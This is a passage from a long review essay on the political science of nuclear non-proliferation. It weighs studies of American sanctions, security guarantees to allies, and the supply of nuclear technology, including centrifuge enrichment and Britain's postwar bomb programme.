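Miller replies that the result for dependence holds when he controls for whether each country had ratified the treaty. Ratification and dependence both significantly reduced the odds of pursuit. He also notes that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the laws were not. This is good evidence that the treaty was not enough at first, but weaker evidence about later decades, when many more countries had joined. Miller accepts that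 the treaty's effect is hard to isolate. Anderson and colleagues cite later quantitative work on the treaty by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) and on the wider non-proliferation regime by Jeffrey Kaplow (2023) as further evidence that American-led institutions helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, sanctions and the treaty both contributed.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began work in the mid-1970s. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, argues that this makes it hard to separate the effect of American sanctions from that of tighter supply. Miller doubts that export controls do much without the threat of penalties. He asks why the controls would have stopped only countries aligned with the United States, when the Soviet Union and the main European suppliers belonged to the same group. This is a strong objection, but American allies may have relied more on Western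 suppliers than other countries did, in which case the controls would have affected them more.

Demand for the bomb may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to sanctions, but this would explain why dependent countries changed most only if the fall was concentrated among them. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that governments integrated into the world economy are less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Many of those governments also trade heavily with the United States, so her explanation and Miller's predict restraint in many of the same places. The timing would support Miller's explanation if these countries were already open to trade before 1976 and changed their behaviour only afterwards. Fading demand also does not easily explain the cases of South Korea and Taiwan, which still faced dangerous enemies when they gave up their programmes.

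Andrew Coe, who also reviewed the book, thinks it neglects the Soviet Union. In his account, the two superpowers colluded to prevent proliferation because each expected that if it let its friends have the bomb, the other would do the same. Soviet cooperation would also have made American pressure more effective, since its targets could not easily turn to Moscow for help. Part of the effect that Miller attributes to American policy may therefore have depended on Soviet cooperation.

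Sarkar questions the threat of sanctions itself, listing many exceptions to a supposedly universal policy. President Carter used waivers to continue fuel shipments to India after a restrictive 1978 law, and Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. She also argues that American economic decline in the 1970s left Washington with less power to hurt its allies, so the sanctions laws appeased critics in Congress but "in reality did little". Miller replies that the United States used and threatened sanctions much more often after 1964 than before, and that it still had the power to derail the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. The exceptions show that a strategically useful country could hope for leniency, but the laws still made a penalty more likely for countries that could not count on being so useful.

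The evidence is weakest on what foreign leaders were thinking. Macdonald notes that Miller often infers whether a threat was credible from whether the target complied, but a government can believe a threat and defy it anyway. She suggests that Taiwan may have continued its nuclear work for a time because it feared the United States would abandon it regardless, or because it thought it could keep the work secret. Miller agrees that more documents from the target governments would have improved the book, but says many remain classified or are in languages he could not use. The problem is worse for countries that never started a programme, because a decision not to start one may leave no documents.

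Coe also questions whether sanctions deserve more attention than rewards. A penalty for pursuing the bomb and a reward for holding back both make restraint more attractive, so either should work if it is credible and large enough. He thinks American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to get the benefits anyway. Miller denies claiming that rewards are less effective in general, and says a stronger alliance might have worked with Pakistan. For a dependent country, rewards and penalties are hard to tell apart, because American aid that continues only while the country has no weapons programme is both a reward for restraint and something it could lose.

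### Whether the threat is losing force

Miller's sample ends in 2000, before several events that critics say have weakened American sanctions. In his commentary for CNAS, he blames a loss of faith in American assurances. His most recent example is from 2018, when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying.

Anderson and colleagues add that other countries can increasingly replace what the United States withholds. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, the American share of the world economy fell from 20 per cent in 1990 to 16 per cent in 2021, while China's rose from 3.2 to 19 per cent. By 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than in 2017, before the United States reimposed sanctions.

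Heavy use of sanctions may speed up this search for alternatives. Anderson and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who links the fall in the dollar's share of foreign exchange reserves, which reached a 25-year low at the end of 2020, to discontent with American economic coercion. Russia, Venezuela and Turkey, all under American sanctions, increased their holdings of gold. Anderson and colleagues still expect economic pressure to outlast other forms of American influence, because the United States is so central to global finance.

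Their case rests on trends and examples rather than a new statistical test, and sanctions could deter fewer states without any change in their success rate. In the example of ten states, suppose trade with China made three of the eight dependent ones secure enough to ignore Washington. Five programmes would then start instead of two. If the United States sanctioned all five and stopped none, the success rate would still be zero, but the number of states deterred would have fallen from eight to five. Weaker deterrence would therefore show up as new programmes in countries that used to hold back.

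South Korea is a better test of whether American sanctions threats still deter nuclear programmes than Iran, which already depended little on the United States when it began its programme. South Korea trades heavily with the United States and hosts American troops. Anderson and colleagues describe recent South Korean "flirtations" with nuclear weapons, which fall well short of a programme, and they do not expect an imminent wave of new nuclear states. If American threats do weaken, Macdonald expects joint sanctions by many countries to matter more, although these are harder to organise.

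## Security guarantees and allies' nuclear programmes

South Korea signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1953 and hosted American nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1991, but it still tried to build its own in the 1970s. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons after 1945. More than half of them were aligned with the United States, while only three had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union.

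### What the cross-country evidence shows

The United States mostly protects states that are in danger, and danger is itself a reason to want a bomb. These counts can therefore make American protection seem to encourage nuclear programmes even if it discourages them. Suppose 20 states face a serious threat and 80 do not. The United States protects 15 of the threatened states, and 5 of those consider a bomb. Of the 5 threatened states without protection, 4 consider one, as do 4 of the 80 safe states. Overall, 33 per cent of protected states and only 9 per cent of unprotected ones consider a bomb, even though protection has cut the share among threatened states from 80 per cent to 33.

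A fair test therefore has to compare states that face similar threats. Earlier cross-country studies, including those by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) and Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), gave mixed results on guarantees. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' inclination to seek nuclear weapons.

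In *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, the political scientist Lauren Sukin calls the cross-country evidence contradictory. Part of the problem is that many studies treat a formal defence pact as a guarantee. Their data leave out the American treaty with South Korea, because the Korean War never formally ended, but include 1945 pacts with Latin American states that would not have involved a nuclear promise. The data also record only whether a pact exists, so a promise the ally trusts counts the same as one it doubts.

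Neil Narang, also a political scientist, found that states without nuclear weapons tended to spend less on defence and were less likely to pursue a bomb when their alliance with a nuclear power was more precise and had stronger institutions. This is consistent with detailed promises reassuring allies, but a nuclear power may also be more willing to make such promises to a state that it already trusts not to build a bomb.

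Allies may also value some commitments more than others. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a threatened state may turn down some forms of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its territory, if it thinks they could drag it into a war. Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional American forces stationed near them, more than by American nuclear weapons, because troops can fight and are hard to withdraw unnoticed. In his account, an ally begins to think seriously about getting its own bomb when it expects or suffers a large withdrawal it had no say in.

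### Reassurance or coercion

A security guarantee could restrain an ally by making it feel safe, or by giving it something to lose. Gene Gerzhoy argues that American threats to abandon the alliance helped end West Germany's nuclear ambitions. Lanoszka objects that if the fear of abandonment makes an ally want a bomb, a threat of abandonment should strengthen that desire.

The objection is weaker if the threat is conditional. Suppose American protection is worth 60 to an ally and a bomb costs 30. The bomb is worth 20 to the ally with protection and 50 without it. If the United States will leave whatever the ally does, the ally gains 20 by building the bomb, so it builds. If the United States will leave only if the ally builds, the ally gets 20 by building and 60 by holding back, so it holds back. As with sanctions, the threat must come with an assurance, in this case that protection will last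 if the ally holds back. If the ally thinks the chance of that is below one in three, holding back is worth less than 20 and the ally builds anyway. A threat of abandonment can therefore deter an ally that still trusts the United States but push one that no longer does to build a bomb.

A survey of European officials and experts is relevant to the difference between conditional and unconditional threats. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 respondents from sixteen NATO countries rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons, first in general and then under several hypothetical scenarios. The scale ran from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

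| Scenario | Average support |
|---|---|
| No scenario | 1.9 |
| The United States refuses to defend the country, or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |
| The United States refuses to defend the country unless it spends more on defence | 2.18 |
| The country doubles its defence spending, without American pressure | 2.06 |

Unconditional abandonment raised support for acquiring nuclear weapons the most, but even then most respondents were opposed. The conditional threat had a smaller effect, which fits the calculation above. However, the condition concerned defence spending, not a nuclear programme, so the survey does not directly test Gerzhoy's claim.

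Nearly half of respondents also said the American alliance was the most important reason their government was not pursuing a bomb. Far fewer chose the risk that the United States would abandon a country that tried, which was listed as a separate reason. This suggests that the alliance restrains these countries more through reassurance than coercion. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage the United States from leaving.

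### South Korea, Taiwan and Japan

In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea, and a South Korean nuclear weapons programme followed. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017), which draws on declassified American records, concludes that President Park Chung-hee sought nuclear weapons because he feared that the United States would remove all its troops and nuclear weapons from the country.

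American officials campaigned against South Korea's nuclear weapons programme from 1974 to 1976. Under their pressure, South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. According to Ladha, President Park Chung-hee then turned to nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without having built one.

The suspicion returned when Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, having promised in his campaign to withdraw American ground forces from South Korea. That year, a nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador in Seoul that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by promising South Korea the same nuclear protection, or "nuclear umbrella", as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that promise and American nuclear weapons on its soil. Only the troop plan had changed. Carter eventually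 dropped the plan, but Lanoszka notes that South Korea continued to violate international safeguards into the early 1980s.

Taiwan came to doubt American support as the United States moved towards recognising the government in Beijing, and its leaders Chiang Kai-shek and his son Chiang Ching-kuo looked for a nuclear option. Ladha finds that they aimed for latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons, instead of a working arsenal because they did not want to lose American support altogether. The remaining support therefore seems to have limited the programme, even though doubts about that support kept it going.

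Taiwan also resumed suspect nuclear work after the United States pressed it to stop in the 1970s. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States with information about the work, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved. The United States had already ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, so it could not threaten to withdraw from the treaty, but Taiwan still relied on American weapons and on American fuel for its power stations.

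Both governments began their programmes after doubting American protection and retreated after American pressure. As in Miller's work, the evidence is weaker on foreign leaders' motives than on American pressure. Neither government acquired a weapon, so the pressure succeeded when measured by the strictest of the four outcomes, although it did not at first end all the work.

Lanoszka's main conclusion is that the United States can deter an ally's interest in nuclear weapons more easily than it can eliminate that interest later. Once an ally has started pursuing them, the United States has to restore the ally's trust in its security guarantee. This may require keeping troops where American politicians want to remove them. Threatening to leave may only confirm the ally's fears. He therefore expects economic and technological pressure to work best, provided the ally depends on American goods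 it cannot easily get elsewhere.

He also warns against giving the United States too much credit. South Korea's programme was an easy target because of its stage of development, while Britain and France, which also feared abandonment, still built nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany gave up the weapons option but kept enrichment and reprocessing technology. American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan. This weakens Miller's argument that the two cases helped to deter other states through the threat of sanctions, because other governments could not learn much from pressure they did not know about.

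Japan's case shows that a government may commission a nuclear study to keep an ally's protection, not necessarily as a first step towards a bomb. In the late 1960s, Japanese leaders feared that the United States would let their security treaty lapse in 1970. According to Ladha, they commissioned studies of whether Japan could build nuclear weapons and then leaked them to American officials to secure an extension. National prestige was also a motive. Datasets that count any official study as "exploring" would still record Japan as taking a step towards nuclear weapons.

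### When a credible guarantee backfires

Most of this research assumes that an ally worries about receiving too little protection. Sukin argues that an ally may also worry that its protector is too ready to fight. A nuclear war over South Korea would do most of its damage there, so South Koreans may prefer a more cautious response than the United States would choose. Nuclear weapons of their own could give them more influence over that response.

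Britain's debate in the 1950s over whether to build a hydrogen bomb offers some evidence that an ally may want nuclear weapons to restrain the United States as well as to protect itself. Britain already had atomic bombs and an American alliance, but Lord Salisbury, a senior minister, argued that it needed the hydrogen bomb to influence Washington and to prevent "impatient elements" there from starting a world war.

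Sukin (2020), in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire*, tested the theory on representative samples of South Koreans in 2018 and 2019. Some respondents read that the United States would be very likely to use nuclear weapons if North Korea used them against South Korea. In the 2019 survey, 71 per cent of this group supported a South Korean bomb, compared with a baseline of 58 per cent (Sukin 2021, *Yongusil 103*). A majority of respondents also thought the United States would draw South Korea into an avoidable conflict. One supporter of a South Korean bomb wrote that its purpose was "to contain the United States".

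Of the survey respondents who supported a South Korean bomb, 72 per cent still did after reading that sanctions would certainly follow. Sanctions could still deter the South Korean government, because it would have to manage the economic damage, whereas a survey answer has no such consequences.

Sukin repeated the test in Britain in April and May 2021, asking 1,233 people to imagine a Russian attack on a NATO country. The experiment varied whether Russia used nuclear or conventional weapons, whether the American response would be nuclear or conventional, and whether British military officials thought that response very likely or very unlikely. Respondents then said whether they approved of more investment in Britain's own nuclear weapons.

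| What respondents read about the American response | Approved of more British nuclear investment |
|---|---|
| Nuclear response likely | 36% |
| Nuclear response unlikely | 33% |
| Conventional response likely | 30% |

The British experiment shows the same pattern as the South Korean one, but it is much weaker. If the 985 people in Sukin's statistical models were evenly spread over the four combinations of likelihood and type of response, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about half the time, and of six points or more about one time in six. Among those who read about a credible guarantee and explained why they favoured investment, 57 per cent wrote about defending Britain or deterring its enemies, and only a small share mentioned fear of American escalation. The experiment therefore supports the theory only weakly, and it concerns a country that already has nuclear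 weapons.

The 13-point gap in the South Korean result is harder to dismiss. But reading about a likely American nuclear strike may have made nuclear war seem closer, or nuclear weapons more useful, without making respondents distrust the United States. Another experiment with South Koreans, *Reassuring Allies in Times of Crisis*, found that American military signals, including nuclear ones, made people feel significantly safer from North Korean attack. The two findings are compatible, because someone can feel safer under American protection and still want South Korea to have its own bomb.

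Many South Koreans seem to want a national bomb even though they trust the United States to protect them. In a 2022 poll by Toby Dalton, Karl Friedhoff and Lami Kim, more than two-thirds favoured a national bomb and 61 per cent were confident that the United States would defend the country in a conflict, so more than a quarter must have held both opinions. Better reassurance alone is unlikely to change their minds. In *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma* (2024), Sukin and Seo report a June 2023 survey of the public in Australia, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They found signs that people feared both being abandoned and being dragged into a nuclear war, and they recommend that the United States show restraint as well as resolve.

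### How adversaries respond

A security guarantee that reassures an ally may frighten the ally's enemy into arming. The enemy's new weapons then make the ally feel less safe, so it asks for more protection and the cycle starts again. Christopher Bohner, then an American naval officer at the Air War College, argues in *The Inadvertent Effect of Assurance on Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that scholars neglect the effect on the enemy because they study only the ally.

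His main example is Japan. In 1960 the United States and Japan signed a new security treaty, and by 1963 they were planning together for a conflict with China. China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964, citing nuclear threats from the United States, and Japan responded by seeking further American assurances. Mao Zedong's government had decided to build a bomb in 1955, so the treaty cannot explain why China started, though it may have made the programme seem more urgent.

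Bohner describes a similar cycle after 2005, when Japan and the United States expanded their work on missile defence. Missile defence threatens an adversary that relies on a small arsenal to deter attack, because it may stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. China was already modernising its forces, and Bohner argues that American and Japanese defences gave it another reason to do so. This plausibly explains why an existing arsenal grew, but he does not compare what China did with what it would have done if Japan had received less protection. American forces in the region also protect Taiwan and South Korea, so China might have built much the same arsenal without the upgrades in Japan.

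### The debate over allied weapons

The doubts that led allies to consider nuclear weapons in the 1970s have returned. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states where people are publicly debating a nuclear option. He thinks many of the states most likely to seek a bomb are now under American protection, and that many American friends no longer consider the United States reliable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that allies would "diversify to hedge against uncertainty". Carney was speaking of dependence in general, but Dalton expects nuclear weapons to look attractive to some governments for the same reason. He suggests these governments may wait for the 2028 American presidential election before deciding.

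South Korea has the strongest public support for a bomb, but its experts have been more cautious. Only 34 per cent of the foreign policy thinkers surveyed for *Breaking Bad*, a study of the country's nuclear option, wanted the government to consider a bomb. A majority said they would support one if the November 2024 election brought back an "America First" policy that denigrated allies. Donald Trump won that election, so 34 per cent probably understates experts' support today.

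Attitudes towards nuclear weapons have also warmed in Japan, according to Sukin and Seo, despite the country's long anti-nuclear tradition. In the 2023–24 survey, German and Polish officials and experts leaned on average against acquiring a bomb. Of the sixteen countries, only Lithuania had an average that reached neutral. But each country had only a handful of respondents, and they answered before Trump returned to office. These findings are evidence of interest in nuclear weapons, which is still a long way from a decision to build them.

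Some people in Washington now argue that the United States should tolerate allies' nuclear weapons. According to Dalton, who opposes the idea, they argue that allies with their own bombs could defend themselves with less American help, and that these weapons might deter an enemy that doubts the United States would risk its own cities. The United States could then stay out of smaller regional wars and concentrate on China. American voters may have some sympathy with this view. In experiments with voters in South Carolina, *The Commitment Costs of Extended Deterrence and US Public Support* found that higher costs of protecting South Korea increased support for a South Korean bomb, but not for withdrawing American protection at once.

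Dalton replies that the United States would remain exposed for as long as it kept its alliances. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, Japan would expect American help and China would plan for attacks on American forces. The ally might also take greater risks. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang to try to provoke a North Korean response that would let him declare martial law, which was dangerous even though South Korea had no nuclear weapons. Dalton also expects North Korea and China to respond to an ally's nuclear weapons by enlarging their own arsenals, which could leave the United States spending more on defence.

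An ally's nuclear weapons can also outlast the alliance. Dalton cites Pakistan, whose programme the United States tolerated in the 1980s and which later became a source of nuclear technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya. Pakistan was never as closely tied to the United States as Japan or Germany is, so the comparison is imperfect. But Dalton's point about permanence holds even if an ally never becomes an enemy, because an ally that builds weapons to depend less on the United States will also have less reason to follow American wishes.

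The ally itself would risk being attacked before its weapons were ready, the danger that Debs and Monteiro describe. Dalton estimates that it would remain vulnerable until it had perhaps 100 weapons able to survive an attack. Until then, adversaries could try sabotage, economic pressure or military strikes. China has already restricted tourism to South Korea and supplies of critical minerals to Japan over disputes much less serious than a nuclear programme. American law would also require sanctions on the ally, so a US government that wanted to keep the alliance would have to find a way round its own non-proliferation rules.

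## Supplying and withholding nuclear technology

A state that wants a bomb needs equipment and know-how, and importing them is often the quickest way to get them. A sale gives the supplier influence but also carries risk, whereas a refusal may lead the buyer to develop the technology alone, outside the supplier's influence.

### What counts as help

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that even apparently harmless civil help, such as training a country's nuclear scientists or supplying it with research or power reactors, makes the country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and ultimately to acquire them. A country with trained people and working facilities can start a weapons programme more cheaply, so it may do so in response to a threat that would not have justified starting from nothing. Fuhrmann measures help by the civil nuclear cooperation agreements between countries.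 His companion study of why suppliers sign these agreements, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), covers more than 2,000 of them from 1950 to 2000.

Four scholars responded in the same journal a year later, in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), and Fuhrmann replied. One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had already published a study that found a different pattern for reactors.

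Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, distinguished "sensitive" nuclear assistance from other kinds, defining it as help designing or building a weapon, the supply of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Of the 156 countries in his sample, 12 received such assistance between 1945 and 2000. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, a recipient's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons was about eight times that of a similar country without it. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, recipients' risk was about four times that of non-recipients.

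The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of the assistance itself. Suppliers don't choose their customers at random, and a state that already wants a bomb is more likely to ask for a reprocessing plant. Comparing only states with programmes removes some of that difference in motive, but not all, because some programmes have much stronger political support than others.

Both estimates also depend on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance first. The result remains statistically significant if Kroenig leaves out any one of these three countries, but not if he leaves out any two. The histories are more persuasive in Israel's case. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists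 and supplied a weapon design, and by 1967 Israel had assembled a bomb. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for sensitive assistance in the 1960s, but both refused, and Egypt never got beyond a rudimentary civil programme.

Kroenig also tested the effect of foreign help with research and power reactors, the kind of assistance that worried Fuhrmann. Countries that had received it were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, although the link was statistically significant in only some of his models. He suggests that some countries may have accepted help with civil nuclear energy in exchange for giving up the weapons option, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended.

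Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) compares countries with and without power reactors, whoever built them. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any one year, compared with 0.20 per cent for other countries. The difference is based on only four programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. If only running reactors count, the countries with reactors have the lower rate, at 0.17 per cent (a single programme) against 0.25 per cent.

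Wealthier and more industrial countries are more likely to build reactors and more able to build bombs. Once Miller allowed for this, having an energy programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, but this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Having a substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by seven. Among countries that pursued the bomb, four of the nine with an energy programme acquired it, as did three of the eight without one. Miller accepts that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. His study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of energy programmes, but a modest one remains possible.

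| Study | What counts as help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil nuclear cooperation agreements | Greater likelihood of pursuing and acquiring the bomb |
| Kroenig | Enrichment, reprocessing, weapons-grade material or weapon design | About eight times the risk of acquiring the bomb |
| Kroenig | Foreign help in building any reactor | Lower risk, but not clearly so in every model |
| Miller | A power reactor running or under construction | No clear effect on pursuing or acquiring the bomb |

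These measures can make the same country count as evidence for opposite answers. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all signed agreements on nuclear power but had not started building a power reactor by 2003, and in Miller's data all five pursued nuclear weapons at some point. In a study of agreements, each can count as a country that received civil help and sought a bomb, provided the agreement came first, while in Miller's study each counts as a country that sought a bomb without an energy programme.

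The results are easier to reconcile if the type of technology is what matters, because an enrichment or reprocessing plant removes the hardest obstacle to a bomb and a power reactor alone does not. An agreement may also be a sign of interest in weapons, since a government considering a bomb has a reason to sign even if it never builds the reactor.

### Supply as leverage

Miller argues that nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Reactors, suppliers and inspectors give foreign intelligence agencies more to watch. In 60 declassified American assessments covering 15 countries, analysts underestimated a weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and 52 per cent if it did not. Analysts were not much more accurate overall about countries with reactors, because they overestimated those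 programmes far more often. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since governments choose what to declassify. But even an exaggerated estimate can bring pressure on a programme. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country had both a weapons programme and an energy programme, and in 9 per cent of the years in which it had only a weapons programme.

An energy programme also gives a country more to lose. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and need enriched uranium fuel. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for them. A government that runs such reactors can import the fuel and risk having the supply cut off, or build an enrichment plant and attract suspicion.

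The United States used this deliberately with Sweden. Swedish officials set up an energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. Their reactors used heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, but the United States supplied the heavy water under an agreement for peaceful use. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors would be cheaper, although these would need American fuel and therefore American inspections. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage countries to choose light-water reactors. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but selling it the technology probably restrained it more than a refusal would have, because a refusal would have left it with reactors better suited to making plutonium.

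Fuel supplies mattered in Taiwan too. At a 1977 meeting on how to answer American demands about the nuclear programme, most of the Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear power to provide half of the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada added to American pressure on South Korea by threatening to withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up its planned reprocessing plant. Miller calls these easy cases for his argument, because both governments already depended on the United States for protection.

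South Africa used its nuclear energy programme to justify an enrichment plant, which later made the uranium for its nuclear weapons. Foreign governments imposed sanctions from the mid-1970s, but these were partly a protest against apartheid. South African leaders did not expect the sanctions to end if the weapons programme did, so they had little reason to comply.

### The gas centrifuge

A supplier loses this leverage if its customers can enrich uranium themselves. The gas centrifuge has made that much easier. It is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, in a near-vacuum. The spinning pushes the gas outwards, and molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 collect slightly more at the wall. The gas nearer the centre is therefore slightly richer in uranium-235. If *v* is the speed of the wall, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher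 at the centre than at the wall by a factor of

exp(Δ*M* *v*² / 2*RT*)

where Δ*M* is the difference in mass between the two isotopes (0.003 kilograms per mole), *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. At 300 metres per second and room temperature, the difference is between 5 and 6 per cent. At 500 metres per second it is about 16 per cent, because the effect grows with the square of the speed.

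Gas circulating slowly up and down the cylinder increases the difference in enrichment between its two ends. One pipe draws off the depleted gas, and another carries the enriched gas to the next machine. If each stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 30 per cent, it takes 7 stages to turn natural uranium into 4 per cent reactor fuel, and 28 to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons. The early stages handle most of the gas and need the most machines, so a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material.

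American officials worried early about the spread of gas centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* includes an estimate that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would take about eight years to build a centrifuge plant. Officials thought such a country would need help from a more advanced one and would struggle to keep the plant completely secret. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff recommended classifying the technology.

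*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that this judgement is out of date. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has not become harder to build, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Kemp concludes that nearly any state could now make one without foreign help and without materials that export controls can cover. Centrifuge plants are also extremely hard to detect, and most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so without foreign governments noticing.

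Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News' *3 Questions*). According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with very limited staff and technical resources, which many developing countries could probably match today. In his account, lack of access to technology held programmes back at first but stopped doing so during the 1970s and 1980s. He therefore wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states seek a bomb, such as security threats and prestige.

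Most of the countries that could build a bomb with centrifuges have not done so, including Italy and Sweden, which both developed centrifuges independently. This supports Kemp's view that motives matter more than technology, but it also means that the spread of centrifuges has so far led more often to latency, the ability to build a bomb, than to weapons.

The 21 programmes may overstate how easily other states could build centrifuges, because governments that start a centrifuge programme tend to be those that expect to succeed. The states that have worried Washington most also used imported designs. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology passed from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The transfers suggest that an imported design saved time or trouble, though they don't prove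 that these countries would have failed without one. Kemp would still keep export controls, because they hinder the spread of faster centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb.

### Management and time

A state with a workable design may still fail to build a working plant. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that the quality of management decides whether many weapons programmes succeed. Scientists and engineers work best when leaders respect their professional judgement. In states with weak institutions, leaders often set impossible deadlines, promote loyal people over competent ones and switch between projects, so a programme can run for years and cost large sums without producing a weapon.

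Iraq fits much of this description. Between 1981 and 1991 it tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, chemical methods, ion exchange and lasers before settling on separating the isotopes with magnets. Kroenig records that the effort cost many billions of dollars. Yet Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the end of its programme. Kemp accepts part of Hymans's argument. He told MIT News that internal weaknesses seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq, and that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse. He and Hymans therefore disagree mainly about how many other countries resemble these two.

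Even a control that only delays a programme can sometimes prevent a bomb, because something else may end the programme first. Suppose a programme has a 5 per cent chance each year of being stopped by a war, a change of leader or a diplomatic deal. A programme that needs 6 years then has a 74 per cent chance of finishing, and one that needs 16 years has a 44 per cent chance. Delay helps less if the government is so determined that no likely event would stop it, or if the control makes it more determined. Britain and China each lost the help of a nuclear partner and built a bomb within a few years.

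### Britain after 1946

Britain had good reason to expect American cooperation after the Second World War. British scientists had shown by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and many later worked on the American project. In September 1944 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan unless both governments decided to end it. But few members of Congress knew about the secret agreement. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country.

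By then Britain had taken several steps towards a bomb. Clement Attlee's government decided in 1945 to set up a nuclear research centre, and that December approved a reactor to produce plutonium. The military chiefs asked for atomic bombs early in 1946. A small group of ministers formally decided to build the weapon in January 1947, five months after the act. The American cut-off therefore came before the formal decision but after the government had approved the reactor, the most important facility.

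The McMahon Act probably made Britain's decision to build a bomb easier. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues in October 1946 that Britain needed its own bomb whatever it cost, because he did not want an American secretary of state to speak to any successor of his as one had spoken to him. Attlee's ministers also feared that the United States might return to isolation and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. But many of them would probably have wanted a British bomb even if American cooperation had continued, because they wanted Britain to remain a great power.

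A negotiation in 1949 offers some evidence of this. American officials proposed to supply Britain with American bombs if it cut back its own programme. Britain would have had nuclear weapons sooner under this plan, but its military chiefs objected that a first-class power should not depend on another country for such an important weapon. Britain proposed a compromise, but in early 1950 the police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, and the talks collapsed. In terms of the earlier worked example, the military chiefs valued independence so highly that even a promise of finished bombs was not enough.

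The cut-off had a clearer effect on speed and cost. British scientists had helped design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos, so they understood the weapon well. But the Americans had kept them away from the plant that produced the plutonium, and Britain had to design its own reactors and chemical separation process. It tested its first device off the coast of Australia in October 1952, more than six years after the act. Continued access would almost certainly have shortened that time, though no one can say by how much.

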